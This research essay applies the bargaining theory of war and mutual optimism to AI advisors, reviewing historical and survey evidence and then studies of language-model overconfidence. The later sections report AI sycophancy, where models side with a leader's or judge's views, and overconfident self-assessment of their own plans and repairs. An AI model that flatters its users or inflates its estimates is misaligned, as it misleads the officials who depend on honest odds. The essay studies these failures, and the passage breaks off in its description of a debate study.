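# Overconfidence in AI advisors and mutual optimism before wars

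## How expectations of victory can block a peaceful settlement

Mutual optimism occurs when two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning a war against each other add up to more than 100%. If one government puts its chances at 70% and its rival puts its own at 60%, at least one is too hopeful, because they cannot both win. Historians and political scientists have used this idea since the 1970s to explain why wars start. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because a government can now use an AI system as an advisor, asking it how a crisis or war would go and what to do about it. An AI advisor may err even if it faithfully serves its government's aims. If two rival leaders each trust an advisor that is too optimistic, they could reach the brink of war with expectations that cannot both come true.

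### The puzzle of costly wars

War destroys lives, money and often part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the fighting ends in. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made this the central puzzle for anyone who thinks that leaders weigh what they stand to gain and lose. In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 in any way they agree on. If they fail to agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning it. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each or $65 and $35.

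Most scholars of war now start from bargaining theory. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, contrast it with an older approach that treated what a state hoped to gain, such as territory or status, as a sufficient explanation for war. Scholars who use bargaining theory assume a conflict of interest and try to explain why the two sides didn't make a deal. Lake and Wan judge that the main challenge to the theory comes from doubts about whether leaders are rational.

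### When two estimates leave no deal

In the general case, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A estimates its own chance of winning at pA and expects the war to cost it cA. B estimates its own chance of winning at pB and its cost at cB. Each side's cost is measured relative to the prize, so a cost of 0.1 means a tenth of what the prize is worth to that side. A state that cares little about the prize can therefore have a high cost even if it expects light damage.

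A expects to get pA − cA from fighting and will turn down any smaller share. B will turn down anything below pB − cB. A settlement can satisfy both only if the two minimum shares fit inside the prize:

(pA − cA) + (pB − cB) ≤ 1

Moving the costs to the other side gives the condition for a settlement:

pA + pB ≤ 1 + cA + cB

The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. When the two sides agree about who would win, their estimates of their own chances add up to 1, and any cost of fighting leaves a range, however lopsided the balance of power. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that even a state that is certain to lose can keep something, because its opponent would rather concede a little than fight. Optimism shrinks the range from both ends, and the range disappears once the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than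 the combined costs of fighting.

| A's and B's estimates | Cost to each | A's minimum | B's minimum | Shares for A that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

In the second row, the two sides together want 1.1 of a prize worth 1, so no deal is possible. In the third row they are just as optimistic, but the war is costlier, so each will accept less and a deal is possible again. Mutual optimism therefore rules out a peaceful settlement only when it is large relative to the costs the two sides expect from war. An advisor who underestimates those costs can block a settlement just as one who overestimates the chances of victory can.

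Slantchev splits the disagreement into the gap between the two governments' beliefs about A's strength and the difference that strength would make to A's chance of winning. Suppose that A is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance, and that neither government knows which. A thinks it 80% likely that it is strong, while B thinks this only 20% likely. A therefore puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while B gives A 0.4 and itself 0.6, as in the table. The excess of 0.3 is the gap between the beliefs (0.6) multiplied by the difference that A's strength would make (0.5). A weapon that nobody has used in battle raises the second figure, since it might prove decisive or useless, and then even a modest gap between the beliefs can rule out every settlement.

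### Blainey's thesis

The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the argument its best-known form in *The Causes of War*, which first appeared in 1973. Wars usually grow out of crises that diplomacy cannot solve, he argued, because "both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power", a line that Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, take as their starting point. Where the order of strength is clear, the weaker side gives way. Where it is in doubt, neither does, and fighting is the test that removes the doubt. A Hoover Institution review of the book lists the seven things that, for Blainey, go into a government's estimate:

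- military strength in the likely theatre of war
- how outside nations would behave
- unity or discord at home and in the enemy camp
- memories of the last war
- the state of the economy
- nationalism and ideology
- the personalities of the leaders

Only the first and fifth of these lend themselves to counting, and then only roughly, which leaves two governments plenty of room to differ.

Blainey also made the stronger claim that most nations entered wars with "an unjustified degree of optimism", with the leaders on each side expecting victory. Lehmann quotes him in *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's 2025 edition, and adds the example of Vladimir Putin, who expected the war to last weeks when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. Blainey based his conclusion on reading about some three centuries of wars. Testing whether leaders overestimate their chances as often as he thought requires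 more systematic evidence.

In the bargaining model, expectations of victory can block a settlement even when only one government expects to win. Estimates of 90% and 40% add up to 130%, just as 70% and 60% do, so they block a settlement under the same conditions, even though the second government thinks it will probably lose. Only one of the estimates has to be above 50% for the sum to pass 100%, as Fey and Ramsay (2007) note in passing in *Mutual Optimism and War*. The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 comes close to this pattern. By Fearon's account, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and so refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance, provided that it attacked at once.

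### Private information and bias

One reason two governments can estimate their chances in the same war so differently is that they do not know the same things. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. In 1904, Japan knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its army, which had seen little fighting. Russia did not know this, or that Japan's intelligence service was far better than its own.

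Fearon argued that strictly rational leaders can disagree about their chances in a war only if they have different information. His argument assumes a common prior, which means that two parties with the same information would hold the same beliefs. But this leaves the question of why two governments that stand to lose from a war don't pool what they know, agree on the odds and settle.

On his account, each side's wish for a good deal stops them. A weak state gains by posing as a strong one, so its rival has little reason to believe what it says. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders expected Russia to bluster and gave the warnings little weight. A strong state may have the opposite problem, since proof of its strength can help the enemy. If Japan had explained its plan of attack to the Russians, it could hardly have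 carried it out. Slantchev describes a starker case from 1950, when China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea by night. Had the Americans seen these soldiers, they would probably have stayed in the South, but they might also have bombed the soldiers, whom China could not protect from the air. The Americans saw no Chinese troops, took this as a sign of weakness and marched north.

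The other answer is bias. Blainey leaned towards this view. He wrote that moods influence military assessments that seem sober, and he blamed patriotic fervour and leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men. Slantchev adds faith in one's own technology. Honest disagreement falls between the two answers. The world is complicated enough that analysts with identical information reach different conclusions about how a new tactic or weapon will perform. Fearon finds this entirely plausible but counts it as a limit on rationality.

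The distinction matters for what might help. A leader who knows that the enemy has secrets has a reason to hold any estimate loosely, and some trustworthy way of exchanging information could in principle bring the two sides together. A biased leader may see the same evidence as the rival and still not move. (Whether fully rational leaders could remain mutually optimistic at all is in dispute, since Fey and Ramsay argue that an enemy's willingness to fight should give each of them second thoughts, and Slantchev and Tarar reject the model behind that argument.)

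### Wars that need little or no optimism

Governments can also fail to reach a deal when one acceptable to both sides exists. Suppose A knows whether it is strong or weak, with the same 80% and 30% chances of winning as before, but B does not. War would cost each side 0.1, and B can make one final offer. A strong A will accept nothing less than 0.7, while a weak A will settle for 0.2. Offering 0.7 guarantees peace, but if A is weak, B gives up half the prize unnecessarily. In the model that Slantchev and Tarar use, B does best to offer 0.2 unless it is more than about 71% sure that A is strong. If A is strong, it rejects that offer and fights. They see this gamble as one way mutual optimism leads to war.

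Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, doubt that optimism explains why bargaining fails. They show that when both sides have private information, bargaining can end in war even if both are almost completely pessimistic, because a weak state that is slightly stronger than it looks may make a tough demand to prove it. This seems a good reason not to treat mutual optimism as the cause of every failed negotiation.

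Commitment problems can cause war even without optimism or uncertainty. Two states may agree exactly on who would win today and still fight if one of them cannot be trusted to keep a bargain once the balance of power has shifted. Suppose both sides know that a state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but will have only a 30% chance in five years. Its rival can promise generous terms for good, but no court or police force will enforce the promise, and in five years the rival will be able to demand more. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now. On Fearon's account, it fears the peace it would have to accept later more than a future attack. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several problems of this kind to large and rapid shifts in power. He also points to Britain in 1939 as a case where learning more made war more likely. The better British leaders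 understood Hitler's aims, the surer they became that no concession they could accept would satisfy him. More accurate forecasts of victory, from an AI advisor or anyone else, would not by themselves prevent wars like these.

### What an AI advisor changes

Fey and Ramsay count advisors' input among the things that give one side information the other lacks. This would include input from an AI advisor that works from one government's secret files. The AI may also have biases of its own, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic AI advisor would play the same role as the yes-men Blainey describes.

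An advisor's confidence matters as well as its leaning. An advisor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so if it gives a 70% chance of victory in each of ten wars, about seven of them should end in victory. Overconfidence can mean being more certain than one's record warrants or rating one's own side too highly, and the two have quite different effects in the bargaining model. Suppose two states have true chances of victory of 70% and 30%. If both advisors are too certain and put the chances at 90% and 10%, the estimates still add up to 100% and a settlement remains possible. If each advisor instead adds 20 points to its own side's chance, the estimates are 90% and 50%, and a settlement is possible only if the war's combined costs are at least 0.4.

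An estimate can do harm only if the leader also believes it. An advisor's true reliability, r, is how often it names the right winner. Its perceived reliability is how often the leader thinks it does, and the two can differ. Suppose that two evenly matched states each have an advisor that puts their own chance of victory at 70%, and that war would impose costs of 0.1 on each side. If both leaders accept the figure, no settlement is acceptable to both. If each leader raises their own estimate only halfway, from 50% to 60%, an even split is still just acceptable to both. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the first outcome more likely.

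The same arithmetic applies when the two sides are unequal. If A's estimate of 0.7 in the table's second row is correct, B is the weaker side, with a true chance of 0.3. An accurate advisor would lead B to accept as little as 0.2 of the prize. If B instead estimates its chance at 0.6, it holds out for 0.5, but A will concede no more than 0.4. Whether a leader in B's position would go to war on that estimate depends on how the advisor arrived at it, how far the leader trusted it and how the leader interpreted A's refusal to give way. Almost no study has followed an estimate through all of those steps.

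## The evidence that states overestimate their chances before wars

Historians usually find that leaders were hopeful on the eve of a war. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera claimed that at least some false optimism preceded every major war since 1740. He counts a government as falsely optimistic if it exaggerates its chances of winning or underestimates the losses and expense of the war. His claim requires only one such government in each war, whereas Blainey thought that leaders on both sides usually expected to win. Van Evera thinks that losers would often have declined to fight if they had foreseen the outcome.

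### Why a list of wars is not enough

Blainey and Van Evera picked their cases because a war broke out, which weakens this evidence. Suppose 10 out of 100 crises end in war, and historians find false optimism before all 10. If they also found it in 20 of the 90 peaceful crises, then a third of the optimistic crises would have led to war and none of the others, so optimism would be a serious danger sign. If they found it in all 90, optimism wouldn't help predict which crises lead to war. Someone who studies only the ten wars can't tell which of these is true.

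Hindsight can mislead too, because a defeat does not by itself show that a government overestimated its chances. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck, and only a record of many such judgments can separate the two. Blainey raised a similar objection to explaining wars by misunderstanding. According to the Hoover Institution review, he dismissed misunderstanding as "a description masquerading as an explanation", since at least one nation had misjudged its bargaining power before every war. The same objection applies to optimism if the only evidence of it is that somebody lost.

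For this reason I would not rely heavily on how often attackers lose. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites counts in which the states that started wars lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and more than half since 1945. Leaders who judged their chances perfectly would produce the figure since 1500 if they attacked whenever those chances were between 50% and 75%. The figure since 1945 is harder to reconcile with good judgment, but a leader may knowingly start a war at poor odds if peace looks worse. Some people interpret Iraq's decision to invade Kuwait in 1990 that way.

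Van Evera thinks five conditions make war more likely, and false optimism is the only one he does not consider rare. But he says that nobody had tested any of the five well, and his own case studies test three of the other four. In his 2018 lecture notes, *What Were They Thinking?*, he notes that misperception can also keep the peace, because a state that does not realise how insecure it is may not start a war it otherwise would. A government that underestimates its ability to defend itself can also cause a war. A fair test therefore has to include crises that ended peacefully, or use evidence of what the two sides believed that does not depend on who won.

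### Secret alliances as hidden strength

Leaders' beliefs are very hard to recover from archives. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, points out that after nearly a century of research historians still disagree about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a quick victory in the west. Records of crises that ended without war are usually even thinner.

Some researchers have instead measured uncertainty, taking an even balance of power as a sign that a war's outcome was hard to predict. Lindsey cites one study that linked uncertainty to more war and another, using a different measure, that linked it to less. Uncertainty also differs from optimism, because two governments that each give themselves a 50% chance of winning are as uncertain as they could be about the outcome but agree on the odds.

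Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub took a more direct approach in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). They looked for strength that historians can now see but rivals at the time could not, and used 36 secret alliances signed from 1815 to 1956. Suppose A has a 40% chance of beating B alone and a 60% chance with a secret ally. A puts its own chance at 60%. B doesn't know about the ally and also puts its own chance at 60%, so the two estimates add up to 120% even though neither government is biased.

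If mutual optimism causes war, states with secret allies should get into more conflicts, and Bas and Schub found that they did. Brian Lai (2004) similarly found that crises were more likely to end in war when states mobilised their forces secretly.

Lindsey doubts that either result isolates the effect of optimism. A government that signs a secret alliance or mobilises in secret may already be planning to attack, and that plan would explain both the secrecy and the war. He adds that a secret could mislead the side that holds it. State A may be so pleased with its hidden ally that it puts its chance of winning at 75% when the true figure is 60%. The rate of conflict would rise either way, so we can't tell from that rate whether leaders misjudged their chances because they lacked information or because they trusted what they knew too much. Alliances from 1815 to 1956 are also limited evidence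 of how well governments can hide alliances and mobilisations now that they have satellites and modern signals intelligence.

### Admirals who could sail away

Lindsey's own test, which does not require knowing what anyone believed, uses battles between sailing fleets. A commander who disliked the odds could usually try to leave. Commanders gave up little by retreating, because neither side wanted that patch of sea, and governments seldom wanted to lose a fleet in a bad fight. English instructions from 1650 told commanders not to engage a more numerous enemy unless they saw some advantage on the spot. Peter the Great told his admirals to avoid battle unless they were a third stronger.

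Some commanders did not overestimate their chances, but these cases were unusual enough to be documented. In 1690 the Earl of Torrington had 56 English and Dutch ships against 75 French ones, and his council of war agreed unanimously to avoid a battle. The Queen ordered him to fight whatever the odds. He lost badly off Beachy Head, and a court martial acquitted him.

Each admiral could see roughly how strong the enemy looked, but he also knew things about his own fleet that the enemy did not. An admiral whose fleet looked weaker would therefore choose to fight only if he knew of an advantage that made up for the gap. So Lindsey predicts that when both admirals have chosen to fight, we should not be able to predict the winner by counting their ships and guns.

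A numerical example shows how the model reaches this result. Ignoring the costs of battle and retreat, suppose that fleets that look like the first have an average strength of 20, and fleets that look like the second have an average strength of 10. Each admiral knows his own fleet's true strength and fights if it is greater than the strength he expects of the enemy. The weaker-looking fleet therefore fights only if its true strength is above 20, while the stronger-looking fleet fights if its own is above 10.

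Lindsey assumes as little as possible about how true strength varies around the average, which in this case produces an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, the fleets above any cut-off have an average strength equal to the cut-off plus the original average. The weaker-looking fleets that choose to fight thus average 20 + 10 = 30. The stronger-looking ones average 10 + 20 = 30, and the visible advantage has disappeared. (An admiral who looks stronger still has a reason to seek battle, since a weak enemy may run and he may catch it.)

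This filter does not apply when one side cannot escape. A fleet trapped against the shore has to fight whether or not its admiral has encouraging information, so the number of guns should predict the winner as usual.

Lindsey collected 92 battles that the British navy fought between 1650 and 1833 with at least four ships on each side. Both sides chose to fight in 34 of them. In the other 58, one side tried to flee and was caught, or could not leave because it was guarding a convoy, had no way out or had orders to fight. He compared each side's share of the guns with the proportion of enemy ships that it captured or sank. Where no count of guns survives, he used its share of the ships instead.

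In the 58 battles, an extra 10 percentage points in a side's share of the guns was associated with capturing or sinking about 15 percentage points more of the enemy's ships. In the 34 battles that both sides chose, the same advantage was associated with only about one point more. This contrast makes the test convincing, because if guns were just a poor measure of strength, they should also have failed to predict the results of the 58 battles.

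Lindsey's statistical evidence is weaker when he compares whole battles instead of the two sides separately. The difference had the expected direction in all four versions of that comparison but was statistically significant in only two. The abstract of his later article, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles*, says only that visible strength was "substantially less predictive" when both sides could have left, not that it predicted nothing.

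Lindsey concludes that these admirals had good reasons for their optimism. The side that was free to avoid a battle usually won when it fought, and an admiral with fewer guns seems to have accepted battle only when he had some hidden advantage. This is the kind of mutual optimism Fearon had in mind, in which both commanders reason sensibly from what they know and one still turns out to be wrong.

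It is less clear that the conclusion applies to governments. Lindsey argues that the admirals' choices were similar to those governments face, and at least a third of the battles caused more than 1,000 casualties. But admirals had unusually strong reasons to judge well. Britain shot Admiral Byng in 1757 after his defeat off Minorca, while Captain Savage Mostyn, who declined to fight two French ships alone in 1745, later became an admiral. A head of government who starts a losing war may suffer less personally than Byng did, and may have sought less information beforehand, a possibility Lindsey takes up in separate work. A government also loses something by backing down when the dispute is over land.

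### Overconfidence in players and officials

Researchers can also ask people for their estimates directly. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had about 200 players rank themselves against the others. The more overconfident players were more likely to make unprovoked attacks. The experiment measured both confidence and attacks in the same people, which studies of past wars can rarely do. However, it didn't assign players their levels of confidence, so something else might explain the attacks. An aggressive person, for example, might both expect to win and enjoy attacking, without the expectation causing the attack. Lindsey's general complaint about laboratory games also applies, because players have little at stake compared with a leader deciding whether to send thousands of people to their deaths.

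Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 officials at four schools that train senior officers and civil servants: the National War College in the United States, NATO's defence college, and one military school each in Canada and Norway. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about three-quarters were serving military officers. In most classes more than 90% took part, an unusually high rate for a survey of officials.

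Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, producing 63,130 judgments in all. Most statements concerned facts that Friedman could check immediately, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A smaller number were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that the officials thought 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time. When they gave a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compared the officials with participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study that recruited more than 2,000 people from the general population. A second comparison group was 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one class at the National War College.

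| Chance given to a statement or outcome | How often it proved true: officials | Good Judgment Project | Online recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials were far more overconfident than the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, but those forecasters answered different questions, and tricky questions make anyone look worse. The officials did about as badly as the people recruited online. Results differed little between soldiers and civilians, men and women, or Americans and foreigners. The officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

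Friedman also graded the officials by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 75% chance to a true statement gets 0.25 squared, or 0.0625, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.250. The average official got 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The officials did know something, because the statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. About 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

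### From excess certainty to mutual optimism

Overconfidence can make an existing disagreement much worse, though it does not produce mutual optimism by itself. Suppose two governments each hold secret evidence that justifies a 55% estimate of victory. If their leaders are well calibrated, the two estimates add up to 110%, and the governments could still settle if the war's combined costs were at least 10% of the prize's value. When the officials in Friedman's survey gave an answer an 80% chance of being right, they were right 55% of the time. If leaders exaggerated to the same degree, each would claim an 80% chance of victory, and a settlement would require combined costs of at least 60% of the prize's value. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured whether leaders exaggerate their chances of victory as much as officials exaggerate their certainty in a survey.

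Friedman also found that the officials were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones, a result closer to mutual optimism itself. Of the statements they rated 10% likely, 32% were true, and of those they rated 90% likely, 57% were true. To check that the wording of the questions did not cause this, he randomly gave some officials one version of a question and others its opposite. Half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions, the sum averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them.

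Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever they are asked to consider. Either tendency could affect two governments that each ask whether they would win. If this bias were the same size for them, their estimates would add up to 110% even without patriotism, flattery or secret information. In the bargaining model, that would rule out a settlement only if the costs the two sides expected from war added up to less than a tenth of the value of the prize. Real leaders have other reasons for optimism that could add to this bias.

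Friedman tested a brief remedy for overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 officials spent about two minutes reading a short account of how overconfident earlier classes had been, and 643 others did not. The average Brier score was 0.274 among those who read it and 0.291 among those who did not, and greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. That is a large improvement for two minutes of reading, but 0.274 is still worse than the 0.250 the officials would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not tell whether the effect lasted.

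These surveys measure quick intuitions. The officials answered without staff, classified files or colleagues to argue with, and they surely put less effort into a survey than into a decision about war. Friedman replies that first impressions tend to stick and that senior leaders often rely on them. He cites the George W. Bush administration, which made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

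### Intelligence analysts who were too cautious

Professional forecasts can also be underconfident. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts who worked on the Middle East were systematically underconfident. Friedman reports mixed results from two smaller American studies. Nicholas Miller found that 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons in US intelligence estimates were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 forecasts by American analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

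I don't think the Canadian result contradicts Friedman's, because the tasks were so different. The analysts were making forecasts as part of their job, and their organisation would have to answer for those forecasts. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that this kind of accountability can make reports less useful. If agencies keep telling analysts to beware of overconfidence without first checking which way they err, the analysts may just become vaguer about everything. Friedman's two-minute lesson helped people who were far too sure of themselves, but it would probably have made the Canadian forecasts worse.

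Excessive caution in intelligence services is less likely than overconfidence to produce mutual optimism. If two sides' true chances of winning are 90% and 10%, and both services soften them to 75% and 25%, the estimates still add up to 100%. But a leader who finds a cautious report unhelpful may fall back on intuition, and the analysts' good habits then have little effect.

### Why overconfidence might survive

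Johnson and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether overconfidence would die out because it leads states into wars that they lose. They placed 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces and gave each one a confidence factor, by which it multiplied its own resources when deciding whether to attack. A state with 10 units and a factor of 2 behaved as if it had 20, so it would attack a neighbour with 15. Its rivals saw its true strength, and both sides' true resources determined the odds in the fighting. In every round, a state attacked the neighbour it thought it was most likely to beat, if it put its chance above 50%, and the winner took a province.

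The states began with a median factor of 1, meaning no bias overall. By the end, overconfident states usually dominated the map. The researchers varied the size of the grid, the number of states and several other settings, and the median factor always finished above 1, with an average of about 1.6. Moderate overconfidence helped states, though very overconfident ones did poorly.

The main reason was that overconfident states fought more often. Many overreached and disappeared, but a few won several wars in a row and became too large to stop. Overconfident states also joined more often in attacks on weak neighbours, and those neighbours then had to divide their defences. More cautious states missed wars they could have won, especially when Johnson and colleagues raised the chance of victory a state required before attacking.

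The advantage shrank as the researchers increased the losses from fighting. It reversed if states were willing to attack at odds below 50%, because only underconfident states then avoided bad wars. The model leaves out bargaining, so it omits the main harm of mutual optimism, which is the loss of a settlement that would have suited both sides. The simulation therefore gives a possible reason why optimism spread among states in the past, but no evidence about how optimistic any real government is. Johnson and colleagues do not claim that overconfidence is still an advantage, and they think the losses from war in this century are probably too great for it to be one.

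### Whether optimism causes war

The best evidence that optimism can cause fighting comes from Lindsey's study of admirals. Guns predicted the winner only when one side had no choice about fighting, which is hard to explain without optimism. But the study covers battles, usually in wars that had already begun, and it points to hidden information more than to bias. The evidence about wars themselves is an association between secret alliances and conflict, which hostile intent could also explain. Friedman's survey is the best evidence of bias among officials, but he measured their judgments and not how they acted on them.

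Even a solid link between optimism and war would not establish how much war is due to optimism, since war can also occur without it, as Fey and Ramsay show. Nobody has estimated how many of the wars on Van Evera's list would have ended in a settlement if both governments had known their true chances. Officials have shown a tendency to believe the claims presented to them, and they would still have that tendency when they asked an AI advisor whether their side would win.

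## How an AI advisor can produce an estimate that favours its own side

A government gains nothing from an advisor that exaggerates its chances of victory, because it could then enter a war it will lose. An AI advisor that served its government's aims perfectly would give accurate odds, even unwelcome ones. An overly hopeful estimate must therefore come from the information the advisor has, what officials tell it, how its developers trained it or whose plans it is assessing, rather than from loyalty.

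### Knowing one side better than the other

An advisor that can read its own government's secret files can take into account strengths that the rival can't see. This alone can make the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than 100%, even if neither estimate is biased. The secret alliances that Bas and Schub studied are an example. An estimate is biased if the advisor makes no allowance for the rival's secrets.

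Suppose two states are evenly matched and each has a secret weapon that adds 15 percentage points to its chance of winning. The weapons cancel out, so the true odds are still 50–50. If each state's advisor counts only the weapon in its own files, each gives its own side a 65% chance, and the two estimates add up to 130%. If past experience suggests an 80% chance that the rival has such a weapon, the right estimate is 53% (50 + 15 − 0.8 × 15).

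*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested how well language models judge what a rival is hiding, using a version of chess in which a player can secretly transfer the king's status to another piece. The opponent wins by capturing whichever piece holds that status. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the rival's royal piece was. Most of the games used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On 62 occasions it captured a piece that it had rated at least 50% likely to be the royal one, and it was right once. Capturing the royal piece would have won the game, so each of the 61 errors was also optimistic about the model's own chances.

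This is a harsh test, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the one the rival is protecting. This model had also ranked as the worst calibrated of 15 on another benchmark. Four other model set-ups showed the same pattern more weakly, in much smaller samples. Joshi adds that a model with poor estimates about the hidden piece can still win the game, so its wins would not reveal the problem.

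### Hopeful reports

An advisor also depends on the reports that commanders and officials give it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that language models cannot determine for themselves what is true, or know when important context is missing. If an army reports that 90% of its tanks are ready for battle when only 70% are, an advisor can reason correctly from the report and still overrate the army.

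If both armies inflated their reports, each advisor's estimate would still favour its own side, because the advisor reads its own army's inflated reports but learns about the enemy from spies and satellite analysts, who have no reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength. An AI system might catch some of the exaggeration by comparing readiness reports with fuel use or orders for spare parts, which few ministers have time to do. This is inference, since none of the experiments described here gave a model inflated reports about its own forces.

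### Training on approval

Developers usually train language models partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the raters prefer confident or agreeable answers, the finished model can end up favouring them too.

Joshi cites research which found that the models used to score answers during training tended to reward confident answers, whether or not they were good, and that this training pushed language models towards overconfidence. This makes an advisor too certain, but does not necessarily make it favour its own side.

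Sycophancy is more likely to tilt the estimate. The closest experiment is in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). The researchers measured what models believed on subjective questions, then asked which position they would rather defend before a judge who held the opposite view. The models tended to choose the judge's position. A leader who obviously hopes to hear that an offensive will work is similar to that judge. However, choosing a side to defend is different from misstating the odds of a war, which the experiment did not test.

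If sycophancy affects estimates of victory, it would shift them toward what the leader already believes, so a pessimistic leader would get a pessimistic estimate. A sycophantic advisor is therefore more likely to increase a leader's optimism than to create it, and it would do the most harm in the cases Blainey had in mind, where both leaders are already optimistic.

### Judging its own plans

A government that asks an AI advisor to draft a campaign will probably also ask it whether the campaign would succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied the same situation in software in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave three models 100 difficult repairs to make, then had another copy of the same model inspect each repair and estimate the chance that it worked. The estimates from all three models were far too high.

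A newer model gave a similar result in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. The model solved nine of the 87 problems that remained after they removed those that were unclear or already solved.

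| Model | Task | Success predicted | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Software repairs | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open mathematics problems | 62% | 10% |

Kaddour and colleagues found that AI models overestimated the chance that a repair would work, whether it was their own or another model's. The models did not consistently favour their own work. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than another company's, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. The researchers suspect that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, before seeing a repair, a model gave it a 45% chance of working and correctly named the main risk. After seeing the repair, it gave 82%, but the repair failed.

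An AI advisor that overrates every plausible plan would produce estimates that favour its own side in a war, even if it had no preference for its own work. It has access only to its own government's plan, because the rival's plan, which might look just as plausible, is secret.

Using a second advisor from another company may not help much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before starting work on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Telling the reviewer to look for faults worked better. With ordinary instructions, reviewers gave 72% of the failed repairs at least a 70% chance of success, and the instruction to look for faults cut that share to 45%. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs about equally, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

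The mathematics study suggests that such estimates can help compare options even when they are too high. When a problem the model solved was paired with one it failed to solve, the solved problem had received the higher probability about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A leader with such an advisor might reasonably use it to choose between two plans, but should not believe the probability of success it gives for the chosen plan.

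Choosing the plan with the best rating can produce an inflated estimate. If an advisor makes random errors in rating ten plans, the top-rated plan is likely to be one it overrated. This may account for part of the gap in the mathematics study, because the model picked the problems it predicted it would do well on. A military staff that asks for many plans and chooses the most promising one would risk overestimating that plan's chances for the same reason.

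### Two debaters who both expect to win

Only one side can win a debate, so researchers can test for mutual optimism by adding the two sides' estimates of their own chances. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) did this with ten language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study staged 60 debates on six policy motions adapted from a school debating championship, with one model on each side. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, both models bet from 0 to 100 on their own victory and explained the bet in private notes.

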